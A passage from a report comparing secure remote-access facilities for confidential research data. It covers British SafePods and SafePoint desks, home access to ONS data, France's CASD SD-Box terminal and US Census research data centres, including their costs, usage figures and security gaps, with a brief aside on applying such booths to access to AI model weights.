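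It is harder to say whether a shared room makes deliberate cheating easier. Another researcher might notice Ruth take out a phone, but the barrier that hides her screen also hides her hands. The camera is probably still the main deterrent.

SafePoint also weakens the case for a single accreditation. The desks are identical but the rooms around them differ, so a data service has to trust that the network applied its standards properly in each one. Perhaps for this reason, a service that has approved SafePods must approve SafePoints separately before its data can be used there.

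For a university, choosing the cheaper SafePoint desk over a SafePod still often looks reasonable. The desk's barrier and motion sensor deal with the ordinary risk that someone glances at the screen, and the coordinator does the same passport check for both. A data service with unusually sensitive records might prefer the SafePod.

### The first hub

The first SafePoints opened on 20 January 2026, on the fourth floor of the library at the London School of Economics (LSE). The network calls a room with more than one SafePoint desk a hub. The LSE hub has two SingleDesks and a MultiDesk, giving four workstations that researchers can book separately. It could hold eight researchers at once, with two at each workstation.

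According to the SafePod Network's *LSE SafePoint Hub launch!*, the hub opened with access to data from ONS, the UK Data Service, the Scottish Government and the Luxembourg Income Study, which holds income data from many countries. Data from the first three had been available in SafePods since at least 2023, so the services that a bad design would harm most had accepted the desk as well as the booth.

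Under the standard grant, the host would pay £21,000 for these desks, and their implied full price would be £42,000. That is less than the £60,000 that simple division gives for a single booth, although the two figures cover different things. LSE may have paid a quite different amount. ADR UK (2026) gave no figures when it announced the opening, and the hub was already under development in the year the network first invited applications, so LSE may have had separate terms.

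LSE was an easy place to begin because it already had a SafePod and many social scientists who use government data. The hub therefore adds capacity where access was already good, whereas the network was originally meant to reach universities far from any safe room. A cheap desk could serve that purpose too, if smaller universities apply for one. ADR UK's annual report for 2024–25, *Enhancing data information and access*, presented SafePoint as a way for any approved organisation in the country to have its own access point.

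On 26 March 2026, a year after applications opened, LSE was still the only SafePoint site on the network's list of live services. Universities may not want the desks, or they may have applied and be waiting for approval, room alterations and delivery. SafePods were also slow to arrive, but 24 of the planned 25 eventually did.

### Who pays after 2026

When Grogan wrote about the network in 2022, the ESRC had committed to funding it until 2026. What happens next is only partly public.

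UK Research and Innovation, the ESRC's parent body, has confirmed £168 million over five years for the wider programme, ADR UK. ADR UK's *Driving future impact* links this decision to an independent evaluation that estimated just over £5 of benefits for every £1 spent. The estimate covers all of ADR UK's work, including the datasets it assembles, so it can't show whether the booths' benefits exceed their cost.

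In February 2026 ADR UK (2026) announced awards of £66.2 million for England, £25 million for Scotland, and about £26 million each for Wales and Northern Ireland, which leaves roughly £25 million. The announcement doesn't mention the SafePod Network, but the network's money could come from the Scottish award, because the Scottish Centre for Administrative Data Research manages the network, and Chris Dibben, who was its director when it launched, is co-director of ADR Scotland. It could also come from the remaining £25 million, since ADR UK promised further awards for UK-wide work, though ONS may need some of that for its own secure system.

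In early 2026 the network was preparing the Aston booth and taking SafePoint applications, which suggests it did not expect to close soon. The SafePoint scheme promises to pay a desk's running costs in full, but Lightfoot doesn't state for how long. A university that accepts a subsidised desk relies on St Andrews to keep the computer, the camera and the booking system working, and couldn't use the desk for secure data access without them.

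## How much SafePods are used, and competition from home access

Researchers booked SafePods about 350 times a quarter in 2023, or a little over once a week for each booth. No later figures appear to be public. ONS had begun letting some people log in from home a year and a half before the first booths opened. The low number could mean that home access has made the booths redundant, or that they serve people and data home access leaves out.

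### From five booths to 24

The SafePod Network launched with five working booths, though the University of Nottingham listed four as open for booking. It had ten by March 2022. Later that spring it reported 15 and expected to reach 24 by the end of the year.

The last third of the SafePods took longer to open. The SafePod Network's news page lists openings at Highlands and Islands in April 2023, Aberdeen in July, Manchester in August and Warwick in November. The network ended the year with 23 of its eventual 24 SafePods.

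### A little over one booking a week

In December 2023, when 450 researchers had registered, Lightfoot reported around 350 bookings a quarter. Across 23 booths, that is about 15 bookings per booth each quarter, or 1.2 a week.

This rate slightly understates use, because four of the 23 booths opened during 2023, and the one at Warwick was open for only two months of the year. If each new booth counts only for the part of the year it was open, and the other 19 were open throughout, the average number of open booths was just under 21. That raises the rate to about 17 bookings per booth each quarter, or 1.3 a week, so the late openings explain very little of the low use.

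The length of the bookings matters more, but the network doesn't publish it. Hosts must open their booths for at least 30 hours a week. The average booth was occupied for about eight of those hours if every booking lasted six hours, or about four if the typical booking was a three-hour morning. Unless many bookings ran much longer than a day, the average SafePod was empty for most of the week.

An average can also hide large differences between sites. Five booths with one booking a week each have the same average as one booth booked once every weekday and four that nobody uses. A host deciding whether to keep its SafePod would want to know how bookings are spread across sites, but the public figures cover only the network as a whole.

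Bookings per person are also low. The network took about 1,400 bookings in 2023, or roughly three for each of the 450 registered researchers. Ruth could hardly complete her study of pupil referral units in three visits. Either a small group of regulars makes most of the bookings, or many researchers work mostly elsewhere and visit a booth occasionally. Some may have registered and never come.

With about 27 bookings a week across the country, each of the 160 coordinators would meet a researcher roughly once every six weeks. That makes the job easy to combine with ordinary library work, but gives the coordinators little practice at checking passports and remembering what each data service allows.

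Without the network's yearly running cost, outsiders cannot work out the cost per booking or judge whether this level of use justifies it.

### The ONS system for comparison

The ONS Secure Research Service is much larger. Kendall and colleagues report that its accredited users rose from 4,080 in April 2021 to 5,705 in July 2024. Logins rose from 3,576 in June 2020 to 6,805 in May 2024.

ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reports that there are over 6,000 accredited researchers, but that only about 1,900 of them are active at any one time, on about 800 projects. The 1,900 are a fairer comparison with the SafePod Network's 450 registered researchers, although some of the 450 use other data services and some are probably inactive too.

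The ONS figure counts logins and the SafePod figure counts bookings, and one booking can involve several logins. A researcher who books the Exeter SafePod for a day might log in at ten, again after lunch, and a third time after losing her connection at three. At home, she might also log in for ten minutes after dinner to see whether a calculation has finished, which nobody would book a SafePod to do. The ONS figure also includes people working in safe rooms, offices, homes and SafePods, while the SafePod figure includes bookings for data that ONS doesn't hold.

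Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units. The network's 350 bookings a quarter come to about 117 a month. If every booking had been for ONS data and had produced five logins, the total would be fewer than 600 logins a month, under a tenth of the ONS total for May 2024. The great majority of work on ONS data therefore happens outside SafePods. Kendall and colleagues don't divide the logins by place, so their figures don't show how much of that work people do at home and how much in an office.

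### Where researchers may use ONS data

ONS calls the security agreement that an employer signs "assured organisational connectivity". Where a researcher may work depends on this agreement and on which of three access levels her project has.

| Project level | Safe room, SafePod or SafePoint | Employer's office | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Level 2 | Yes | If the employer has an agreement | No |
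| Level 3 | Yes | If the employer has an agreement | If the agreement covers home working |

A researcher must satisfy both conditions. If her project is at Level 3 but her employer's agreement covers only its offices, she can't work at home. If her employer has no agreement, she has to use a safe room, a SafePod or a SafePoint, even for data that other people can access from home. Nobody may log in from outside the UK.

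For a dataset like LEO, the SafePod competes mainly with the researcher's office. LEO's conditions match Level 2, so if Exeter has an agreement, Ruth can work on the data in her office and doesn't need the SafePod.

Three groups of ONS users still have a strong reason to book a SafePod. For people with Level 1 projects and people whose employers haven't signed an agreement, the only alternative is a safe room. The third group is people who live far from their own office. If Ruth moved to Newcastle and kept her job at Exeter, she could use LEO in the SafePod at Northumbria University instead of travelling to Exeter each time.

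The second group is probably shrinking. ADR UK's *Data access points* counted 137 agreements, and its *Data access across the UK* counted 156 a year later. That increase of 19 was nearly as large as the total number of SafePods ever installed. An agreement can also cover a whole university, while a SafePod has one desk. When the number of organisations passed 100, ONS told its users that hundreds of researchers no longer needed to travel or book.

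The agreements are unevenly spread, though. London and the South East had 91 of the 156 agreements but, going by the sites listed by ADR UK and the network, only three of the 24 SafePods (at the London School of Economics, The National Archives and Oxford). The East Midlands had three agreements and two SafePods. So there are more SafePods per agreement where fewer employers have made their own arrangements. Wales is an exception, with four agreements and no SafePod, though one of the two ONS safe rooms is in Newport.

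This doesn't prove that the booths fill a gap, because the universities that host them often have agreements too. For example, the University of York's *ONS research data access* says the university's researchers can use either a secure room or the SafePod in the library. The SafePod there probably matters most to visitors and to people with Level 1 projects.

Home access has compliance problems too. ONS has reminded users that a small number of researchers connected through their home internet without going through their employer's private network, some by accident and some on purpose. ONS could evidently detect this, since the connection comes from the wrong IP address.

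### The other data services

Researchers can also use SecureLab, the UK Data Service's system for its most sensitive data, from their offices. According to *UKDS SecureLab*, the service's guide to data from sources other than ONS, approved researchers should work from their organisation's desktop computer or the safe room. Home working needs further permission. *Homeworking for Special Licence and Secure Access Data* (Ife and Clarke, 2025) explains that some SecureLab projects aren't eligible, and that researchers must email to check theirs. Each team member then applies separately and must use a computer that their employer manages. For some datasets, the service may also check the computer and the network.

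The UK Data Service's *Annual Report 2024–25* describes a simpler application for home working. It also announces that researchers can now make notes in SafePods, which removes one disadvantage of the booths compared with working at home.

SAIL Databank, based at Swansea University, holds linked health and government records. Kendall and colleagues count 33,361 logins to SAIL between May 2022 and August 2024, about 1,200 a month. The SafePod Network had only about 117 bookings a month in 2023 across all data services, so most work on SAIL data must also take place outside SafePods.

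It is unclear whether people can still reach SAIL from a SafePod. SAIL was one of the three services available at launch, and the SafePod Network still lists it when describing itself. But the network didn't include SAIL among the services it announced for the LSE SafePoint hub. This may only mean that SAIL hasn't approved the newer SafePoint desk.

Other services have come in more gradually:

- The Scottish Government and Health and Social Care Northern Ireland had joined by the end of 2023.
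- National Records of Scotland, which keeps the country's census and its records of births and deaths, joined in March 2023.
- The Leeds Institute for Data Analytics, part of the University of Leeds, joined in March 2024.
- The Luxembourg Income Study had joined by January 2026.
- Public Health Scotland expected to join in early 2024 but doesn't appear on the later lists.

For these services, ADR UK refers researchers to its data catalogue, which lists the permitted access routes for each dataset. There is no single national rule on home access, and a researcher who combines data from two services may be able to use one dataset at home but not the other.

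Leeds is the clearest case of SafePods widening access to data instead of duplicating another route. ADR UK's *Leeds Institute for Data Analytics data now available through the SafePod Network* (2024) explains that before Leeds joined the network, researchers could use its data only in its own safe rooms. A researcher in Aberdeen had to travel to Leeds, but could then use the SafePod at her own university once Leeds had joined. According to ADR UK's *Our data services*, Leeds also accepts data from other organisations, so a charity or company could deposit confidential records there and let researchers use them from SafePods without building its own secure system.

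Researchers can use a SafePod only for datasets that the data service makes available remotely. Kendall and colleagues found that NISRA, Northern Ireland's statistics agency, still didn't provide remote access to all its datasets, although some were available through ONS. Ulster University has a SafePod, but a researcher who needs a NISRA dataset that isn't available remotely must still go to the agency's secure room in Belfast.

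### Growing demand, and a booth to give away

In 2023, Lightfoot cited "growing demand" for SafePods and reported that bookings had risen steadily since the launch. They probably had, but the number of booths rose from five to 23 over the same period, so total bookings could have risen even if each booth was used less. To show that demand per booth was growing, which is what matters to a host, the network would have to publish bookings per open booth for several years.

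The notice offering a SafePod for relocation, however, may be a sign of low use. The SafePod Network doesn't name the host or say why it no longer wants the booth, and the library might equally have needed the floor space or lost its trained coordinators. The network could have stored or scrapped the booth, so the offer also suggests that it expected another university to want it.

Both the claim and the notice could be right if demand is concentrated in a few places. LSE added four SafePoint workstations to a library that already had a SafePod, which suggests the SafePod was not usually empty. The University of the Highlands and Islands disappeared from the network's list of live sites within three years of opening its booth. Its students and staff are scattered across the north of Scotland, so many of them would have to travel a long way to use a single booth.

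The SafePod Network also seems to be moving towards smaller and more mobile equipment. It has added a third SafePoint model, the MiniDesk, which has one monitor and seats one person. It is developing SafePack, a portable case for use in people's homes, so it presumably thinks that some people would rather not come to the library.

### Has home access replaced the booth?

There is a strong case that home access has drawn routine work away from SafePods. Working under an employer's agreement with ONS is free for the researcher, as the University of Dundee points out. A SafePod is also free, but she has to book it and travel there during opening hours. The login figures suggest that most researchers work at their own desks when they can, and a growing number of employers can offer them that choice.

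But one would also expect low use of a booth that exists for exceptional cases. Suppose a dataset at Level 1 has 20 users across the country, who each need five sessions a year. They would add only 100 bookings to the annual total of 1,400. But a user in Aberdeen would otherwise have to travel to Hampshire or south Wales, and might well give up the project. A count of bookings gives her session the same weight as that of someone at York who used the SafePod because the office was noisy.

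The network and the data services could use their existing records to work out how many bookings come from people who aren't allowed to use the data in an office or at home, but nobody seems to have published this breakdown. ONS knows the level of every project and which employers have agreements, and it approves each booking for its data. If such people made 300 of the 350 bookings in a quarter, SafePods would be providing access that is otherwise available only in safe rooms. If 300 bookings came instead from people who could have worked in their office or at home, the network would mostly be providing quiet rooms at public expense.

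Without it, the most plausible answer is that office and home access have taken most of the routine work and SafePods handle the rest. Data owners largely decide how much that is. An owner who moved a popular dataset from Level 1 to Level 2 would quickly remove much of the need for SafePods, and an owner worried by a leak could restore that need just as quickly.

This makes booking numbers a poor guide to whether a similar booth would suit frontier model weights. A developer that now gives outsiders no white-box access would be unlikely to start by allowing it from home, so at first the booth would not compete with home access, and its use would depend on how many people the developer approved.

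### The wait before the first session

Approval also limits how much SafePods are used, because nobody can book one without an approved project. Most respondents to Kendall and colleagues' survey said that getting access to data had taken at least four to six months. Interviewees described waits of more than a year for new projects, and data that did not arrive within the time allowed for a PhD. Just over half of respondents were satisfied overall with how easy it was to get access.

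Waiting times differ between services. SAIL took an average of about eight and a half weeks from the start of an application to access, excluding 2020 and 2021, when its staff fast-tracked pandemic research. The UK Data Service reports that it has cut the average time to access sensitive data by 64%. It can now approve some changes to existing projects itself, such as a new team member, and does so in three working days. ONS replaced its application system in 2025 and expects the new one to speed up approval.

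All of these improvements come from changes to the paperwork. A SafePod does not affect an ethics review or a tax official's decision about whether to release a table. Researchers in a SafePod also use the same remote computer, so they still face the problems that some described to Kendall and colleagues, such as busy servers and a weekly restart that interrupts long calculations.

A booth can remove one delay. If Ruth worked for a small charity with no ONS agreement, the charity would have to meet ONS's security standards before she could access the data from her office. The SafePod Network has already done the equivalent work for its booths, so she could book one as soon as her project was approved.

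For most people, a SafePod saves travel time. Suppose Ruth would otherwise have made ten trips to the safe room in Titchfield, each with four hours of travel. The SafePod would save her 40 hours, or about one working week. By comparison, the average LEO application in 2025 took almost 18 weeks.

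## The French SD-Box, a secure terminal placed at the researcher's institution

With a SafePod, Ruth doesn't have to travel to Titchfield, but she still has to book a session and go to the library. France sends the secure equipment to the researcher's own institution. The SD-Box is a small desktop terminal that plugs into an ordinary screen, keyboard and mouse. To open a remote session, the researcher must insert a smart card, type a code and scan a fingerprint. The room must have a lock, but the hosting conditions don't require a camera, purpose-built walls or a coordinator.

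The Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), or secure data access centre, designed the SD-Box and runs the servers it connects to. The French statistical agency INSEE created the centre in 2010, according to *Le centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD)* by Gadouche, the centre's director. *Le CASD* (Marquier, 2025) describes it as a non-profit public body with six members, including INSEE, the national research agency CNRS and the Banque de France. CASD holds the data, but the ministry or agency that deposited them sets the procedure for deciding who may use them.

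### Why CASD built its own hardware

Before designing the box, CASD's staff visited similar centres elsewhere in Europe. They wanted a highly secure system that a researcher could install easily and that would barely affect her university's computers. According to CASD, they soon rejected software for the researcher's own computer because they considered it unsafe, expensive and hard to install. They thought adding card and fingerprint readers to machines that other people manage "could have become a nightmare".

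The SD-Box avoids a weakness of office and home access in Britain. When Ruth logs in to ONS from her University of Exeter laptop, ONS relies on the university to keep the laptop free of programs that could record her screen. CASD supplies and updates the SD-Box, so the session doesn't pass through a computer that the researcher's university manages.

The SD-Box stores no research data. Gadouche (2026), in *Environnements de calcul sécurisés*, shows it connecting to the project servers through a secured channel and a firewall. According to CASD's *Infrastructure*, each project has its own server, where all the processing happens.

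The host's contract (CASD, 2019) requires internet access on port 443, which secure websites normally use, so most universities probably have to change little on their networks. The host must keep the box switched on and connected so that CASD can install updates, and must tell CASD if the box will be off for more than a month.

### Card, code and fingerprint

To log in, the researcher waits until the box's display shows that she may connect, then inserts her card and types her PIN. She then picks a project and puts her finger on the sensor. Someone who finds the card can't use it without the PIN and the researcher's finger. According to CASD's *Faster connection times*, people with several projects used to need a separate card for each.

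The system recognises a finger by its minutiae, the points where the ridges end or fork. Under the 2019 contract, the minutiae were stored only on the researcher's card, and CASD kept no biometric data. According to CASD's *Guide utilisateur* (2026), the current handbook for researchers, they are now on CASD's servers, encrypted with a key that exists only on the card. CASD's staff can't read the minutiae under either arrangement, but a stolen card would now contain the key but not the minutiae. A researcher who loses her card has to go to CASD in person for another.

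When the researcher leaves the desk, even briefly, she must take the card out of the reader. Her calculations continue on the server, and she returns to her session by logging in again with her fingerprint. If she forgets to remove the card, the data may stay on the screen, protected mainly by the office door. The SafePod's monitor doesn't depend on her remembering a card.

### From enrolment to a released table

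Claire, a hypothetical economist at the University of Rennes, wants to do a French version of Ruth's study with school and tax records, but she first needs permission. MATE-SHS's *CASD retour d’expérience* (2023), a presentation to a French network for social science methods, describes how a researcher who wanted housing records drawn from tax data went through an online portal and the national committee on statistical secrecy before reaching CASD.

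Once she has permission, Claire attends an enrolment session by video. CASD holds one a month, and registration closes a week beforehand. Over about three hours, staff explain the law, the security rules and the checks on outputs, and demonstrate the system. She also takes a ten-question quiz, which staff go through with her afterwards. She must then travel to CASD's office in Malakoff, just outside Paris, where staff take her fingerprints and give her the card. The enrolment is valid for six years, and she can use the same card for later projects.

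Meanwhile, her university signs a contract with CASD and a form agreeing to host the box. According to the French version of the contract, CASD (2019), supplying a box takes about 15 days on average. Claire can then use it whenever she can get into the room, because the service runs day and night except during maintenance and faults.

Claire's remote desktop has the usual statistics programs, including R, Stata and Python, and a folder that she shares with her team. She can't reach the internet from it, print, or paste anything out of it. She can import up to 5,000 characters of text without help, enough for a page or two of code, and it arrives within about two minutes. CASD's staff have to import anything else, and they don't accept executable programs. She may bring in data to link with the tax records only if her permission explicitly covers the link.

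To export a table, the researcher puts it in a compressed folder with a description of its contents and sends a request from inside the session. A staff member then approves the whole folder, removes some files or rejects it. Most requests take one or two working days, but large or complicated ones can take five or more. CASD will check intermediate results as well as final ones, whereas the UK Data Service releases only final results.

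CASD rations checking by charging for it. A project normally starts with 20 credits, each worth 30 minutes of checking. Ten more cost €318, or about €64 an hour, which gives researchers a reason to submit fewer, better-prepared files.

Some projects can also use automatic exports, if the organisation that deposited the data agrees. The system checks the size and frequency of these exports, but nobody reads them before Claire receives them. In this respect the French system can be less strict than the British ones, however secure the terminal is. If Claire included a list of individual incomes by mistake, it would leave the secure server. The depositor can inspect the file later, and CASD keeps exported files for at least five years. The fingerprint login makes it harder for Claire to claim that someone else used her account, but it can't prevent the mistake.

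### What the host promises

The hosting form, CASD's *Bon d’hébergement de point d’accès SD-Box®* (2017), records the building, floor and room number. The host must keep the box in a secure, locked room away from corridors and busy areas, with the screen visible only to the user, and must email CASD before moving the box. Nobody at the university may repair or alter the box, or put a sticker on it, without written consent.

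The contract doesn't describe any automatic response to someone opening the box, such as erasing its keys. Moving the box might stop it from working, because the host has to declare the range of internet addresses from which it will connect. If CASD blocks all other addresses, the box wouldn't work at Claire's home. It would probably still work in a colleague's office, since both offices are likely to use the university's addresses.

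Claire could also copy the screen without opening the box. CASD's *New SD-Box version* describes two HDMI ports, the standard sockets for a monitor. A recorder connected between the box and the monitor could save everything she saw, more legibly than a phone could, unless the box encrypts its video signal. CASD forbids any attempt to capture the image and allows only a screen, keyboard and mouse to be connected to the box, but Claire is alone in the room, so nobody there would stop her from connecting a recorder.

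CASD may, at its own expense, audit a host's site with 48 hours' notice, though the host can delay the visit by up to a month in exceptional circumstances. A host that has broken the rules gets eight days to fix the problem, or longer if it can show that it needs more time. CASD can also cancel all of a host's SD-Box subscriptions after a breach, so one researcher's carelessness could end access for colleagues in other departments. Those colleagues therefore have a reason to care about the researcher's precautions, such as where the screen is placed.

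In mid-2026, CASD's *Visits to SD-Box hosting sites* announced a round of inspections over the following months. Inspectors were to check where each box was, how its screen was positioned, and whether anyone had tampered with it. If CASD publishes the results, they will show how well hosts follow the rules for the room, but less about what researchers do there. A host with two days' notice could turn a monitor away from a window before the inspection, and an inspector who comes once won't see a researcher take out a phone in another month.

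### What it costs and who uses it

CASD charges research institutions €37 a month to rent a box, according to its *Price List*, whose rates date from January 2023. The standard package, which covers the server, one user and the first 20 output credits, costs another €253. A project must last at least a year. The yearly charges below are for a team sharing one box and don't include discounts or any fees for the data.

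| Team | Yearly charge | Per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | €3,480 | €3,480 |
| Two researchers | €3,948 | €1,974 |
| Four researchers, with the next larger server | €5,664 | €1,416 |

Most of the money pays for computing and support rather than the terminal, and these charges have risen faster than the box's rent. In CASD's *Example Purchase order*, for a project starting in August 2018, a box cost €35 a month and a year for two people came to €2,945 before any discount. At the 2023 rates, the same project costs about a third more, though the box costs only €2 a month more.

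One institution has to pay for all the data access on a project, but others can pay for the boxes. A university that hosts a box someone else has funded pays nothing unless it damages the box or fails to return it, in which case it owes €827. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers get discounts. Even so, a small project has to pay for access in France, while in Britain both the SafePod and the ONS system are free to the researcher.

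In April 2015, CASD had more than 250 access points in France and five other European countries, serving nearly 1,000 users on over 350 projects (CASD, 2015). That was more than ten times as many access points as the SafePod Network ever installed, probably because a box needs no building work and a host can send it back.

The number of boxes may well have grown since then, as the service has. CASD's *L'accès sécurisé aux données sensibles* (2023) reported over 1,000 projects and 3,500 users since the launch. By March 2026, CASD reported 2,081 projects, 1,237 institutions and 8,330 users. These are running totals that include people who finished their work years ago, so they can't be compared with the number of active ONS researchers.

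CASD says companies have also used the service to give outside researchers, start-ups or consultants access to their data, including the bank BNP Paribas, the insurer Generali and the electricity grid operator RTE. TikTok has used CASD's technology to pilot access for researchers, according to a headline on CASD's website. These firms were willing to let outsiders study their data but not to hand it over, which is also the position of an AI developer that keeps its weights secret.

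### Securing the terminal or the room

The SD-Box offers better proof than a SafePod of who logged in. At a SafePod, the coordinator checks Ruth's passport only once per booking, and Ruth could lend someone her swipe card afterwards. The SD-Box checks Claire's fingerprint at every login without needing anyone on duty, so her research assistant couldn't log in from another town with a borrowed password. But Claire could log in and then give the assistant her chair, and the box couldn't detect the change.

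The SafePod has a camera and a phone locker, so it is much better protected than the SD-Box against that second person and against photographs of the screen. Claire works in an office with her phone in her pocket. CASD forbids her to photograph the screen, even when it shows only a login page or an error message, unless it has asked her to in writing, but someone still has to catch her doing it. CASD sells session recording as an extra for health data, at €32 a month for each user. The recording presumably covers only the remote desktop, so it wouldn't show a phone held up to the monitor.

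How much this matters depends on the researcher. The SD-Box suits careless and impatient people, who cause most problems in Desai and colleagues' experience. It makes password sharing difficult, and they have less reason to look for a way around it because it is in their own building and needs no booking. A researcher who intends to steal data would run less risk of being caught at an SD-Box than in a SafePod, which has a camera.

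Claire's main inconvenience is the trip to Malakoff, which she makes once. Ruth has to go to the library for every session and leave when it closes. But Ruth's arrangement is better for working around the country, because she can book any SafePod, while Claire's box stays in the room named on the form.

The terminal is probably also cheaper per researcher, though the published figures are only roughly comparable. Renting a box costs €444 a year, or about €110 per user at the 2015 ratio of four users to a box. The £1.5 million grant for SafePods comes to about £3,300 for each of the 450 researchers registered at the end of 2023, or £330 a year if the booths last ten years. Both figures are too low. The SafePod figure leaves out whatever the hosts paid, and many of the 450 may rarely visit. The French figure leaves out the office, which the university provides, and the part of CASD's running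 costs that its fees don't cover.

An SD-Box is poor value for a researcher who rarely uses it, even if it is cheap. If Claire needed only three sessions with the data, her university would still have to pay for a full year, so a booth that she could book for three mornings would suit her better.

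## Staffed research rooms at host institutions in the United States and Germany

Claire works alone at her SD-Box, and Ruth works alone once she has shut the SafePod door. The US Census Bureau and Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) rely more on on-site staff. At an American centre, the Census Bureau employs the staff member and the host organisation pays for the post. At IAB's guest sites, the host's staff supervise researchers on IAB's behalf.

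### How an American university gets a centre

The Census Bureau holds confidential records on American households and firms. Outside researchers once had to study them at its headquarters near Washington, but in 1994 the bureau began opening secure rooms around the country, now called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Universities, Federal Reserve banks and other research institutions house them. The bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* put their number at 37 in February 2026.

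The Bureau doesn't appear to publish the number of users. The SAP Governance Board's *2025 SAP Annual Report* counts 317 applications for confidential federal data in 2025, but that figure covers all agencies and leaves out people working on projects approved earlier.

Dana, a hypothetical American economist, wants to know whether factories that survive a recession pay their workers less afterwards. She needs the Bureau's records on individual businesses. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Access at Your Institution* describes three ways for her university to give its researchers access:

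- It can join a consortium, whose members share the cost of a centre that one of them houses. Dana must then travel there, unless her project qualifies for the Bureau's limited remote access.
- It can host a branch of an existing centre. The existing centre's director applies to the Bureau on its behalf.
- It can host a full centre, with approval and some of the money coming from the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder.

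When the Bureau last revised that page, in December 2024, it was not accepting applications for branches or full centres and had no timetable for reopening applications. A university without a site could therefore only join a consortium.

A new host has to build a room, for which the Census Bureau's *Guidelines for the Development and Operation of a Federal Statistical Research Data* (2017) call for walls that run from the floor slab to the slab above, solid doors, and bars across any air duct wide enough for a person to crawl through. The host also installs motion sensors and intruder alarms. Security staff from the Department of Commerce, which includes the Bureau, inspect the room, run the badge readers and cameras, and can view the footage from Census headquarters.

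The Bureau supplies the thin clients (about nine in a typical centre) and the router that links them to its servers, but the host pays for them through start-up fees. The Bureau also handles the data, background checks and output checking.

### The administrator

Every centre or branch must have a Census Bureau employee, the administrator, on site for at least 20 hours a week. In its 1998 call for proposals, the programme stated that one purpose of the post was to instil the Bureau's "culture of confidentiality" in researchers.

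Much of the job is helping people through the bureaucracy, which America's DataHub (2023) calls "concierge" work. An experienced administrator helps Dana write a proposal that the Census Bureau is likely to accept. This is hard because the project must benefit the Bureau's own statistics as well as economics. Once she starts work, the Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) tells her to take almost every question to the administrator and not to contact other Census staff directly. If she has a new idea, the administrator works with headquarters to decide whether it falls within her approved project. If she wants to bring in code she wrote at home, she emails it to the administrator.

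The quality of this help varies. The 2017 guidelines allow up to half of the centres to have a junior administrator, who concentrates on access and security. The junior administrator can be a doctoral student working half-time. Administrators usually serve at most two terms of two years, so a centre may lose an administrator who has only recently learned the job.

The administrator is also often absent while researchers are using the room. Most researchers can enter outside business hours, including on holidays, but the Census Bureau warns them to expect little or no support at those times. A centre that meets only the minimum has its administrator there for 20 of the 168 hours in a week. If Dana works on a Sunday night, she enters with a badge and an alarm code, and she may be the only person in the room.

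She may also have her phone with her. She can't use it to make calls, send messages or go online in the room, but she can listen to music stored on it. The American centre is less strict about phones than a SafePod, where the phone normally stays in a locker.

The Bureau compensates with stricter checks on the researcher. Dana submits fingerprints to the FBI, passes a background investigation and swears the same oath of confidentiality as Census employees. If she unlawfully discloses data, she could be fined up to $250,000, imprisoned for up to five years, or both. In terms of the Five Safes, the American system relies more on "people" and, at least at night, less on "settings" than its bars and motion sensors suggest, because the sensors protect the room only against burglars.

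### What the host pays, and what reaches the researcher

In 2017, the Census Bureau published an estimate of what a host institution would pay it over five years. The yearly averages depend mainly on who does the administrator's job.

| Yearly payment to the Bureau | With a half-time student | With a full-time administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | $44,387 | $133,204 |
| Output checking | $16,800 | $16,800 |
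| Infrastructure | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $91,187 | $180,004 |

The administrator accounts for about half of the lower total and three-quarters of the higher one. The host also pays for building work, rent, utilities and an executive director, usually a professor released from some teaching. A branch within 50 miles of its parent centre can share the parent's administrator, which avoids the largest cost. A branch 50 to 250 miles away needs its own part-time administrator, and any site farther away has to be a full centre.

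The National Science Foundation offered new centres up to $100,000 a year for three years. After that the host must cover the costs, and it can decide whom to charge. Some hosts let their own staff in free and charge outsiders, some waive fees only for graduate students, and some divide free places among the members of a consortium. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) gives the usual charge for a researcher from outside the consortium as around $15,000 to $20,000 a year. Projects using other agencies' data incur further fees, according to a presentation from the Dallas–Fort Worth centre (Bondurant, 2022).

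Dana's costs therefore depend largely on her employer. If she moves to a university outside the consortium, she could go from paying nothing to $15,000 a year for the same work at the same desk.

### Whether a nearby centre changes research

Nagaraj and Tranchero provide the best published evidence on whether a researcher's distance from an access point matters. They tracked the publications of 10,060 economists in the United States who do mainly empirical work, from 1990 to 2019. Because centres opened at different universities in different years, they could compare how economists' output changed after a centre opened at their university with how it changed over the same years for economists who had no centre. They also allowed for different trends at universities of different research strength.

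A centre raised the number of papers using its confidential data by between 116% and 118% of the average. The average was only 0.005 papers per economist per year, so a university with 100 empirical economists would produce about 0.6 extra papers a year.

The effect on publications in leading economics journals was smaller in percentage terms, about 18%, but larger in absolute terms. The same 100 economists would publish about 14.9 such papers a year instead of 12.6. Citations and the number of papers cited in policy documents also rose.

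Nagaraj and Tranchero found no sign that economics departments were already improving in the years before their universities opened centres, which would have made these results misleading. Their interviews suggested that the timing often depended on accidents, such as a change of university leadership, and that the funder wanted to spread centres across the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one. Nagaraj and Tranchero also found no effect on theoretical economists, who have little use for the data, and similar results for universities that were in the same city as a centre but did not house it.

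The evidence for the rise in data use is more convincing than the evidence for the rise in top publications. Papers that use the data are too few to explain 2.3 extra papers a year, and when the authors excluded everyone who had used the data, the effect on output fell by only about a quarter. They attribute the rest to economists who learn from colleagues' work in the centre and adopt similar questions and methods. They support this by showing that the gains occurred only among economists who cited research based on the data or had colleagues who used it. But economists who publish more have more opportunities to cite any kind of research, so the citation test may partly pick out people who were productive for other reasons.

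Researchers 50 miles from a centre use the data less than half as much as those close by. Beyond five miles, most use is by researchers with outside funding, who can pay an assistant to get clearance and sit in the room for them. In a later chapter, *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) found that users are still mostly established researchers at prestigious institutions.

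Nagaraj and Tranchero also compared a centre's benefits with its cost, which they put at up to $185,000 a year. They valued an extra top publication at $26,916, based on what universities implicitly pay for one through salaries. On these assumptions, a centre is worth its cost to a consortium of four or five institutions. The calculation leaves out the cost of the host's floor space, but it also leaves out any benefit to the Census Bureau or to fields other than economics.

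A new SafePod would probably affect research less than a new American centre does. During the years studied, nearly everyone who wanted the American data had to work in one of these rooms, whereas many British researchers can log in from their offices. An American centre also comes with an administrator who helps with proposals, and the study can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of the room.

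### Germany's guest rooms

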